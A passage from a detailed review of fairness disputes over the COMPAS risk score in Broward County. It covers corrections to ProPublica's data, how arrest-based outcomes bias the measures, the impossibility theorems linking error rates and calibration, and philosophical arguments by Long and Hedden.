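ProPublica's main finding, the gap in error rates, still holds after the data are corrected. But the rate at which COMPAS "correctly predicted" recidivism falls from the 61 percent ProPublica reported to 52 percent, and among white defendants the label was wrong slightly more often than right.

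The correction also weakens ProPublica's argument that the tool underestimated white defendants' risk. ProPublica based this on fewer white defendants having the higher-risk label than reoffending, but in the corrected data 32 percent have the label and 30 percent reoffended. Among black defendants, 57 percent have the label and 43 percent reoffended.

Correcting the error also slightly weakens Northpointe's case. The gap in PPV grows from about 4 percentage points to 6, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.008). Predictive parity is therefore only approximate in these data, though the difference still runs in the opposite direction to the bias ProPublica reported. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues both used ProPublica's file without noticing the error, so the reoffending rates they published are too high. Their comparisons between races are less affected. Barenstein redrew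 several published charts of reoffending at each score and found lower rates throughout but similar relative patterns. In a logistic regression of reoffending on score and race, like the one Flores and colleagues ran, extra reoffenders mostly change the constant rather than the coefficients.

### Matching, coverage and the race column

ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to criminal records with an estimated error rate of 3.75 percent. The estimate comes from only 400 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5.5 percent. A wrong match can hide a defendant's new arrest or attribute someone else's arrest to the defendant.

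These mistakes are too rare to explain the gap in false positive rates. The black rate would fall to the white rate only if the matching had missed new offences by about 500 of the 805 black defendants who were labelled higher risk and had no recorded new offence. An error rate of 3.75 percent implies only about 140 mistakes of any kind among the 3,696 black defendants in the file.

Arrests made outside Broward County are harder to count. Criminal Justice Datasheets notes that the clerk's database holds only local charges, so a Broward defendant arrested in Miami is recorded as not reoffending. Offences committed elsewhere before the screening are also missing. Barenstein adds that nobody knows what happened to people who left Florida or died. These gaps make the recorded reoffending rate too low and could distort the racial comparison if one group moved around more than the other.

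Time in custody is a minor source of error in the data. Criminal Justice Datasheets warns that the two-year clock starts at screening, even though someone in jail has less opportunity to reoffend. ProPublica required non-reoffenders to have spent two years outside jail and prison. It did not apply this rule to reoffenders, but Barenstein estimates that fewer than 2 percent of them committed the new offence while in custody for the old one. Removing those people would lower the reoffending rate by less than one percentage point.

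Barenstein reports in an appendix that ProPublica dropped the last 756 people in its numbering for no apparent reason, although many had been screened early enough to follow for two years. He also notes that the county's own data contain very few screenings in June and July 2013. Rudin and colleagues had also noticed people with low scores and long criminal histories, and others with high scores but no recorded priors, which may mean that their records are incomplete.

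The error in the age column matters more for the regressions. ProPublica calculated everyone's age as of April 2016, so defendants appear one to three years older than they were at screening. A man who was 23 when staff scored him in early 2013 can therefore fall in the 25 to 45 age band. This makes ProPublica's control for age even cruder. Because age has a large effect on COMPAS scores, some of that effect could end up in the coefficient for race if black and white defendants differ in age.

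The sheriff's office gave each person a single race category, with 343 people under "Other". Because a person can be Hispanic and also black or white, some Hispanic defendants may have been recorded as white. In the FBI incident records described below, agencies recorded almost every Hispanic victim that way. Nobody has established how often Hispanic defendants were recorded as white in Broward. If those defendants resemble the ones recorded as Hispanic, who were less likely than comparable white defendants to get the higher-risk label, moving them out of the white group would probably raise that group's false positive rate slightly and narrow the gap with black defendants. This kind of error could distort results about Hispanic defendants, such as those in *The Biased Algorithm*, more than the comparison of black and white defendants.

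### How unequal policing distorts the measures

Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome, here arrest, and the outcome of interest, here crime. It distorts comparisons between racial groups when the chance of arrest for the same conduct depends on race, or on something related to race such as neighbourhood. If the police missed the same share of offenders at random in every group, all the reoffending rates would be too low, but comparisons between groups would be less distorted.

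Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 people and behave identically. In each group 50 people reoffend, and a tool gives the higher-risk label to 30 of those 50 and to 15 of the 50 who do not reoffend. The police catch 80 percent of the reoffenders in group A but 40 percent in group B, and the label does not affect who gets caught.

| | Truth, both groups | Recorded, group A | Recorded, group B |
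| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 53% | 27% |

Someone who saw only the arrests would conclude that group A commits twice as much crime and that the tool is unfair to group B. The false positive rate rises most in group B because many of its offenders are never caught, and those labelled high risk are counted as false positives. The false negative rate stays accurate only because the police in this example catch labelled and unlabelled offenders equally often. If they watched people with long records more closely, that rate would be wrong too, because those people also tend to have high scores.

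A criminal record is also an input to the score, so unequal policing can distort both the input and the outcome being predicted. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, describe two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed less crime, since it takes fewer offences to build up the same record under heavy policing, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will learn to rate this person as riskier, and it will look more accurate for doing so because the arrests it is tested on come from the same police.

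Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county, using real data on later arrests and simulated data on later crimes. When they assumed that neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour, a model with age, past arrests and location predicted the simulated crimes less well than a model without location. The simulation shows that adding location can worsen predictions of crime with realistic records, but how often this happens depends on facts about behaviour that nobody can observe.

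### How much hidden crime would change the COMPAS findings

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how much unrecorded reoffending would overturn the findings from Broward County. They call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists." To simplify the algebra, they assume that nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit and that the record is complete for black defendants. Any hidden recidivists are therefore additional recidivists among white defendants.

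Let h be their number and h₁ the number of them who have the higher-risk label. Moving them from the non-reoffenders to the reoffenders in ProPublica's table of white defendants gives

false positive rate = (349 − h₁) / (1,488 − h)

false negative rate = (461 + h − h₁) / (966 + h)

positive predictive value = (505 + h₁) / 854

If white defendants actually reoffend as often as black defendants, at 51 percent, the data miss about 294 white recidivists, or 12 percent of the white group. Nobody knows how many of the 294 were labeled high risk, but the formulas limit the possible error rates. The white false positive rate would be between 5 percent (if all of them were) and 29 percent (if none were), still well below the black rate of 45 percent. The white false negative rate would be between 37 and 60 percent, still above the black rate of 28 percent.

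Both gaps may be wider than ProPublica reported. Counting the white defendants who reoffended but were not rearrested would shrink the false positive gap only if less than 23 percent of them were labeled higher risk, and the false negative gap only if more than 52 percent were. Between those values, both gaps would grow. A share in that range is plausible because 23 percent of white defendants who were not rearrested had the label, as did 52 percent of those who were.

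The gap between arrest and crime matters for Northpointe's defence, which attributed the unequal error rates to unequal base rates. If the difference in base rates came entirely from white offenders escaping arrest, the error rates would still be unequal, because COMPAS would still give higher scores to black defendants.

The evidence that favoured Northpointe is more fragile. When the outcome is arrest, the score ranks people about equally well in both races, with an accuracy of about 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 12 percent hidden recidivists, the figure for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. Calibration is even more sensitive. In a regression of reoffending on score and race, hidden recidivists amounting to 4 percent of white defendants could produce a significant racial difference, and at 7 percent the difference would appear however they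 were spread across the scores. A chi-squared test, which compares the races at each score separately, shows no significant difference in the recorded data (p = 0.49). The difference would become significant if 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being caught.

The figure of 20 is a worst case, though, and reflects the test more than the tool. Fogliato and colleagues expect hidden recidivists to be scattered across the scores, in which case it would take many more of them to produce a significant result. They also repeated the exercise with sentencing data from Pennsylvania, where a score they had built appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If about 7 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, that score would be calibrated against actual crime, and adjusting it to fit the arrests could make it less fair.

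Whether white offenders escape arrest more often than black offenders depends on the offence, and the evidence that they do is strongest for drugs. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, while black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Minor offences like these make up most arrests, and ProPublica's general recidivism measure includes them.

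Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate the size of the effect for four other risk tools, using arrest records from Harris County, Texas. They first compared black and white people of similar age, sex and arrest record, and found that black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Then they used national surveys to estimate how many offences go without an arrest in each group, added simulated offences to people's records and matched them again. The gap grew to 4.5 to 11.0 points. The direction of this result is informative, but its size depends on applying national arrest rates to a single county and on how the simulation distributed the added offences.

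### Are arrests for violent crime a better measure?

Many criminologists prefer to test risk tools against arrests for violence. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, give three reasons. Victims' descriptions of violent offenders match the racial make-up of the people arrested. Earlier studies found that, among violent crimes known to the police, black offenders were less likely to be arrested than white offenders. Officers also have less discretion about assault or robbery than about marijuana possession. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded from such evidence in 2018 that arrests for violence are close to a racially unbiased measure of offending.

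To test this, Fogliato and colleagues studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states, not including Florida, had reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. They looked at whether the police made an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
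| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were black. Within each area, black and white offenders had similar arrest rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, but they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

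Fogliato and colleagues reply to Beck and Blumstein that similar averages can hide large differences between offenders. Someone who commits an assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to be arrested as someone who commits one in Memphis, so a tool trained on data from both cities would underestimate crime in Memphis. Most rapes reported to the police lead to no arrest, so a tool may underestimate the risk that sex offenders pose. When the researchers controlled for the circumstances of the crime, the remaining link between race and arrest was mostly small, but its direction changed with the victim's race and other details. They conclude that arrest is a biased measure of crime, even violent crime.

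A follow-up, *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023), accounts for crimes that never reach the police. It uses a national survey of crime victims to estimate how often each kind of violent offence is reported, and applies those rates to the FBI records. By this estimate, police heard about fewer than half of the offences, and about one in five ended in an arrest. The arrest rate was 21 percent for offences by white offenders and 17 percent for those by black offenders, a difference well within the margin of error. After controls for the type of crime, only robbery showed a clear racial difference, with higher odds of arrest for white offenders.

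Both studies show that violent arrests are a poor guide to how much an individual offends. But neither gives much support to the more specific worry about COMPAS, that arrest records exaggerate black defendants' violence because police arrest them more readily for the same act. If anything, police arrest black offenders less readily on average. Beck and Blumstein's claim therefore holds up reasonably well for national averages but badly for particular places and people, and it may not apply to Broward County at all. These studies also count arrests per crime, whereas a COMPAS audit counts people with at least one new arrest, and frequent offenders have more chances to get caught.

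### Which of ProPublica's figures survive

| ProPublica's figure | After Barenstein's correction | If arrests miss some crimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rates of 45% (black) and 23% (white) | Unchanged | The gap remains if the additional uncaught offenders are white |
| False negative rates of 28% and 48% | 28% and 49% | The gap remains on the same condition |
| PPV of 63% and 59% | 55% and 49% | Both too low; either group could have the higher true value |
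| Base rates of 51% and 39% | 43% and 30% | Both too low; the true gap is unknown |
| 45 percent higher chance of the label in the regression | Probably similar, since the model already controls for reoffending | Compares people with similar arrests, who may differ in crime |
| High scorers reoffend at 3.5 times the rate of low scorers | Unaffected, since ProPublica did not use the two-year file | Holds for arrests only |

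The two corrections can be combined. In Barenstein's data, it would take about 269 hidden recidivists to raise the white reoffending rate to the black rate. The white false positive rate would then lie between 7 and 29 percent and the false negative rate between 34 and 64 percent, so the racial gaps in both error rates would again remain.

These limits assume that the record for black defendants is complete. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova say that dropping this assumption does not change their results qualitatively. But if only about one violent offence in five leads to an arrest, many reoffenders may be uncounted in both groups, and many of the people whom ProPublica counted as false positives may have committed new crimes. ProPublica's error rates are therefore reliable for rearrest in Broward County, but both they and the predictive values that Northpointe cited in reply are much less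 certain as measures of who committed another crime.

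## Proofs that the fairness measures conflict

In 2016, Northpointe defended COMPAS's unequal error rates by pointing to the different base rates of reoffending among black and white defendants. The defence is partly right. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk tool cannot have both predictive parity and error-rate balance, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. But the proof does not require a gap in error rates as large as the one in Broward County.

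### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the conflict for tools that sort people into two classes, such as low and higher risk. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. Then p × N people reoffend and (1 − p) × N do not, so by definition

correct higher-risk labels = (1 − FNR) × p × N

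wrong higher-risk labels = FPR × (1 − p) × N

PPV is the correct share of all higher-risk labels, so the wrong ones divided by the correct ones must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting the two lines above into that ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This involves no assumption about how the tool works, so it holds for any table of labels and outcomes. In ProPublica's two-year file, p is 0.514 for black defendants and 0.394 for white defendants, and the three factors are

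black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

white defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

These are the false positive rates that ProPublica published.

Now suppose a tool has the same PPV and the same false negative rate in both groups. The last two factors are then equal, and the false positive rates have to differ by the ratio of the first factors, 1.059 / 0.649, or 1.63. The only escape is a higher-risk label that is never wrong, since the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. If white defendants had the PPV and false negative rate of black defendants, their false positive rate would be

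0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.275

or about 27 percent, against 45 percent for black defendants. A gap of 17 percentage points would remain, compared with the 21 points ProPublica found.

It would be a mistake to conclude that base rates "explain" 17 of the 21 points. If black defendants instead had the PPV and false negative rate of white defendants, their false positive rate would be 38 percent, and the gap would be 15 points. It is safer to split up the ratio of the two false positive rates, which is 1.91:

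1.91 = 1.63 (base rates) × 0.85 (PPV) × 1.38 (share of reoffenders labelled higher risk)

The slightly higher PPV for black defendants narrows the gap. The last factor widens it, because COMPAS gave the higher-risk label to 72 percent of black reoffenders but 52 percent of white ones. Barenstein's correction lowers both groups' base rates but leaves the first factor at roughly 1.75, so the conflict is just as strong in the corrected data.

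### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

A critic could reply that the trouble comes from squeezing a ten-point score into two labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that the conflict also arises for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
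- **Balance for the positive class.** Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false negative and false positive rates. Calibration here is slightly stricter than in the definition used for COMPAS, because it requires scores to be probabilities and COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. But if people who score 6 reoffend at the same rate in both groups, replacing the 6 with that rate gives a score that meets the stricter condition.

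Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let μ be a group's base rate, x the average score of its reoffenders and y the average score of its non-reoffenders. If ten people score 0.3, their scores add up to 3, and by calibration 3 of them reoffend. Adding up over all the scores, the group's total score equals its number of reoffenders, and so its average score equals its base rate:

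μx + (1 − μ)y = μ

which rearranges to

(1 − μ)y = μ(1 − x)

If x is less than 1, dividing gives y / (1 − x) = μ / (1 − μ). The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so μ / (1 − μ) must also be the same in both, which is impossible if the base rates differ. With different base rates, x must therefore be 1, which makes y zero. Every reoffender then scores 1 and every non-reoffender scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

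With Broward's base rates, for example, if a calibrated score averaged 0.60 among both black and white reoffenders, it would have to average 0.42 among black non-reoffenders and 0.26 among white non-reoffenders.

The proof uses only the average score, so it requires less than full calibration. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem with this weaker requirement. The theorem holds for any method of producing the score, including a judge's private estimate and a model that receives race as an input. Therefore, neither adding race to a model nor removing every proxy for it can eliminate the conflict.

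The same equation gives the size of the conflict. Call the amount by which black defendants' average score exceeds white defendants' the score gap, and work it out separately for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. For calibrated scores, some rearranging gives

μ(white) × gap among reoffenders + (1 − μ(white)) × gap among non-reoffenders = difference in base rates × (1 − (x − y))

where x and y are the averages for black defendants. The left side is a weighted average of the two gaps. If the score is useless, x equals y and the weighted average is the full difference in base rates, 12 points in Broward. It shrinks only as the score gets better at separating reoffenders from non-reoffenders. COMPAS's two labels separate them poorly. If everyone's score is the reoffending rate for their race and label, x − y is only 0.08, and the weighted gap is 11 points.

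Two recent papers prove more general results. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that for any model that is calibrated overall, the weighted violations of the three conditions add up to a fixed total, the "total unfairness budget". *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound on the violations that applies even if calibration fails. The difference in calibration errors plus the weighted score gaps must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome. With labels as accurate as COMPAS's, that distance is about 0.46 among black defendants, so the violations must total at least 5.6 points in Broward.

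### One cut-off, two distributions of risk

The identity and the theorem prove that error rates must differ but explain little about how the difference arises. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain it with what economists call infra-marginality. The usual test for discrimination in law and economics looks at people at the margin, close to the cut-off, and asks whether a black defendant needs the same risk as a white one to get the higher-risk label. Error rates are averages over everyone above or below the cut-off, including people far from it, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on where the cut-off lies.

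Suppose a tool knows everyone's true chance of reoffending, and two groups of 100 people are spread across three levels of risk.

| Chance of reoffending | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 30 people | 50 people |
| 50% | 40 people | 40 people |
| 80% | 30 people | 10 people |

The tool gives the higher-risk label to everyone with a chance of 50 percent or more, whatever their group. The average results are as follows.

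| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 26 / 50 = 52% | 22 / 62 = 35% |
| False negative rate | 6 / 50 = 12% | 10 / 38 = 26% |
| Positive predictive value | 44 / 70 = 63% | 28 / 50 = 56% |

All the gaps run in the same direction as in Broward, with group A corresponding to black defendants, even though the tool estimates everyone's risk correctly and treats people with the same risk the same way. Even PPV differs, because more of the people labelled high-risk in group A are far above the cut-off. A calibrated score can therefore fail predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off to it.

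To bring group A's false positive rate down to 35 percent, the tool would have to leave about 17 of group A's 40 medium-risk people unlabelled while labelling all 40 in group B, even though medium-risk people in both groups have the same chance of reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error-rate balance mainly for this reason.

They also show that a group's false positive rate can fall while its treatment gets worse. Suppose the police arrest 50 more members of group A for minor drug offences, each with a 20 percent chance of reoffending. None of them gets the higher-risk label, but 40 of them join the non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate drops from 26 of 50 (52 percent) to 26 of 90 (29 percent). Group A now looks better off than group B, although the only change is the 50 extra arrests.

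The Broward data fit this account. Corbett-Davies and Goel trained their own model on ProPublica's file to predict arrests for violence, which the file records for 21 percent of black and 12 percent of white defendants. The model ranked people about equally well in both groups (accuracy was 0.76 for black and 0.75 for white defendants), but its risk estimates were spread differently in each group, so black defendants had a much higher false positive rate at a cut-off of 25 percent. The researchers then grouped low-risk and high-risk black defendants together and gave them all the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the ranking accuracy for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

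The proofs are strong evidence that a gap in false positive rates is a poor test for bias on its own, because even a faultless tool would produce one. They are weaker evidence that COMPAS is faultless, because scores that exaggerate one group's risk also raise that group's false positive rate.

### How close to equal the measures can get

The proofs rule out exact equality, but a court might accept measures that are nearly equal. Chouldechova considers which measure to give up. If white defendants' rates stay as ProPublica recorded them, each combination below for black defendants satisfies her identity.

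| | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| Black, with equal PPV and false positive rate | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Black, with equal PPV and false negative rate | 38% | 48% | 59% |
| Black, with equal error rates | 23% | 48% | 70% |
| Black, with all three within 5 points | 28% | 53% | 64% |

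Chouldechova warns that the first of these changes would greatly reduce accuracy, since more than two-thirds of black reoffenders would be labelled low-risk. She thinks unequal PPV is the better choice in at least some cases, and suggests using a different cut-off for each group to produce it. She adds that allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a large range of error rates possible. That is true, but the error rates can be fully equal only if the difference is at least 11 points.

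The last row is the most relevant to the claim that Broward's gap was inevitable. At the recorded base rates, each of the three measures could differ by no more than five points between black and white defendants. But the false negative rate for black defendants would rise from 28 to 53 percent, so the tool would miss nearly twice as many black reoffenders. The identity also doesn't guarantee that a real score could produce these numbers without being deliberately made less accurate.

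In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied near-equality more systematically. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfied the identity for two groups. They found 3,640 when they required exact equality and 199,314 when they allowed differences of up to ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Solutions were most common where both base rates were near 50 percent. Broward, with base rates of 51 and 39 percent, is thus a fairly favourable case.

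They then tested five real datasets on exam results, student performance, loans, diabetes, and employment and travel. COMPAS was not among them. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute, they used a computer to search for a set of people to select so that both error rates and PPV were nearly equal across groups. The search found such a set for at least one selection size in 29 cases. One of the failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where 27 percent of rural students and 9 percent of urban students had the outcome.

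For those results, the computer used everyone's actual outcome to pick the set, and Bell and colleagues capped the share of correct picks at 70 percent to imitate an imperfect model. The results show that a suitable selection exists, but a model that has to predict the outcomes from age and criminal record may never produce it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would.

### Calibrating the score but balancing the labels

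*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows another way to avoid the conflict. It requires calibration only of the score, and equal error rates only of the label produced by applying a single cut-off to that score. Kleinberg and colleagues had placed all their conditions on the score, and Chouldechova had placed all hers on the label.

Broward's base rates can illustrate the trick. Suppose some classifier gave black and white defendants alike the error rates that COMPAS has for all defendants together, a false positive rate of 32 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent. The shares who reoffend would then be

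| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk label | 67% | 56% |
| Low-risk label | 37% | 26% |

Each person then gets the percentage in their cell as a score, so the scores are calibrated by construction. A judge who applies a 50 percent cut-off to everyone, without looking at race, recovers the original labels and their equal error rates.

This method works only if the cut-off falls between the two scores in both groups. A cut-off of 60 percent would fail in this example, because white defendants with the higher-risk label have a score of only 56 percent. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, provided the data are informative enough to support a classifier with equal error rates. More informative data make such a classifier easier to build, so deleting informative variables can make the two goals harder to combine.

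They report that their method, when applied to COMPAS, eliminated the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. This does not contradict Chouldechova, who had suggested that the imbalance was unavoidable for a tool with predictive parity, because the method gives up predictive parity. In the example, the higher-risk label is right for 67 percent of the black defendants who have it and 56 percent of the white defendants. The average scores are also unbalanced, at 56 for black reoffenders and 45 for white reoffenders. The score has to depend on race, since black and white defendants with the same label get different numbers. The labels also have to depart from the best available estimates of risk, so some people end up on the other side of the cut-off from where their own risk would put them.

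Other researchers start from a calibrated score and equalize a different measure. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions with equal predictive values across groups, which an ordinary cut-off does not provide. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the predictive values differ between groups by at most twice the largest calibration error.

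Zehlike and colleagues instead let the user decide how much weight to give calibration and each of the two balance conditions, and adjust the scores to match. They tried the method on the COMPAS data, simulated scores, and product rankings from an online shop. It cannot satisfy all three conditions, but they argue that a compromise suits the law, which often requires balancing conflicting rights rather than picking one.

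### What the proofs leave open

The choice of which measure to prioritize depends on moral arguments about what the measures are for. The proofs don't settle it, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation.

The proofs show that some measure will differ between the groups, but they do not vindicate COMPAS, because the size of the difference depends on the tool's accuracy and its cut-off. ProPublica called bias in risk scores "mathematically inevitable" in a headline of December 2016, but a better predictor with the same base rates could have had smaller gaps. Chouldechova looked at whether other recorded differences could explain the gap in false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of white defendants of getting the higher-risk label, and still had 1.7 times the odds after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and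 the type of charge. As with ProPublica's regression, the remaining gap could reflect race or the questionnaire answers missing from the file, and the identity is compatible with either.

Calibration also does not show that a tool was designed fairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank refuses many creditworthy black applicants who live in high-default areas. A risk tool that ignored information that would separate low-risk from high-risk black defendants could also be calibrated.

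Finally, the proofs treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead models people whose decisions to comply with the law depend partly on how a classifier will treat them. It proves that some classifiers then achieve both error-rate balance and predictive parity, even for groups that face different costs and produce different evidence. By Chouldechova's identity, a classifier that makes errors can do this only if people's responses make the two groups' base rates equal. ProPublica's data cannot show whether defendants in Broward would respond to a risk score this way, because they record one tool with one set of cut-offs.

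## Philosophical arguments about which measure shows unfairness

The proofs show that COMPAS could not have satisfied every measure of fairness in Broward County, but a tool only has to satisfy the measures that fairness requires. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that the theorems mostly reveal conflicts between flawed criteria, not a limit on fairness. Philosophers and legal scholars have since tried to work out which criteria are flawed. Several doubt that unequal false positive rates make a tool unfair, but they disagree about what, if anything, the difference in those rates in Broward is evidence of.

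### Long's case against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Robert Long (2020) begins *Fairness in machine learning* with an example about a caving trip. The organisers must exclude anyone over six feet tall, but they know only people's stride lengths. Men and women with a stride of 160 have the same 80 percent chance of being too tall, and the organisers exclude everyone whose stride is at least that long. Because men are taller on average, the rule excludes more men than women, including more who are short enough to go. In Long's example, among those short enough to go, it wrongly excludes 40 of 80 men (50 percent) and 20 of 100 women (20 percent).

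The rule would work the same way if stride revealed nothing about sex, so a gap in false positive rates does not prove that a tool has detected group membership through proxies.

Long's main argument is about a teacher who grades papers from two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in both sections one B in five is a mistake. So 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 get a B (10 percent), against 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40 percent). Filbert, an A student in section 2 who got a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where the teacher would have used the same rubric. The general argument is:

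1. A higher false positive rate in your group gives you no reason to prefer belonging to another group.
2. If a gap in some measure gives you no such reason, you cannot complain of unfair procedure because of that gap.
3. If no member of a group has such a complaint, the gap is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.
4. So a gap in false positive rates is not enough to make a procedure unfair.

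The first premise is the doubtful one. If the teacher misjudged A papers equally often in both sections, the false positive rates would be equal. For a single rubric to produce rates of 10 and 40 percent, the A papers in section 2 must look more like B papers. In Filbert's case, that resemblance is just a fact about the papers. A black defendant who will not reoffend may likewise have a record that looks risky, but perhaps partly because police arrested him for conduct they would have overlooked in a white man. If so, he would have scored lower had he been white, and he does have a reason to prefer being in the other group. But his complaint is about how he got his record, and the false positive rate is at most a symptom of that.

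Long also considers a case in which the high-risk label brings a benefit, with officials using COMPAS to pay cash to people at high risk of rearrest. At ProPublica's cut-off, 45 percent of the black defendants who were not rearrested would get the money, compared with 23 percent of the white ones. To equalize these false positive rates, officials would have to set a higher cut-off for black defendants and refuse some of them while paying white defendants at the same risk. Long thinks fairness gives no reason at all to do this. Equalizing false negative rates would also favour white defendants, because officials would otherwise fail to pay 28 percent of black reoffenders and 48 percent of white ones.

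He argues that fairness depends on the cut-off instead. A judge who wants the best expected outcome should detain a defendant if the chance of rearrest is above

p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

where each pair of letters stands for the value of an outcome. TN is releasing someone who stays out of trouble, FP is detaining that person, TP is detaining someone who would have been rearrested, and FN is releasing that person. If correct decisions are worth 0, a needless detention costs 3 and a mistaken release costs 1, the cut-off is 3/4, or 75 percent. If detention does more damage to black defendants, so that a needless one costs 4, their cut-off should be 80 percent. Long would accept that difference because it reflects harm and not base rates.

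He considers calibration necessary once the cut-offs are right. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60 percent for black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8. The chance that the detention is needless is 20 percent for a white defendant and 40 percent for a black one.

By Long's standard, the similar rearrest rates at each score in Broward are evidence that COMPAS is fair, and the false positive rates do not count against it. But he does not conclude that using it is fair, because arrests are probably a biased measure of crime, and he thinks abolishing most pretrial detention would plausibly be fairest.

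### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden tests eleven fairness criteria with one example. He asks whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to, and leaves aside whether people use its predictions fairly.

Each person in the example receives a coin at random and goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is biased and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores which room the person is in, the labels are not proxies for the rooms, and no other method can be expected to predict better.

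Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails.

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
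| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

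Each row corresponds to a criterion that requires the two rooms to be equal, and the predictor violates all ten. The eleventh criterion is calibration within groups, which it cannot violate, because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75 percent chance of heads in either room. Hedden's argument is then short:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every fair predictor satisfies it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
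3. It violates ten of the eleven criteria.
4. So none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

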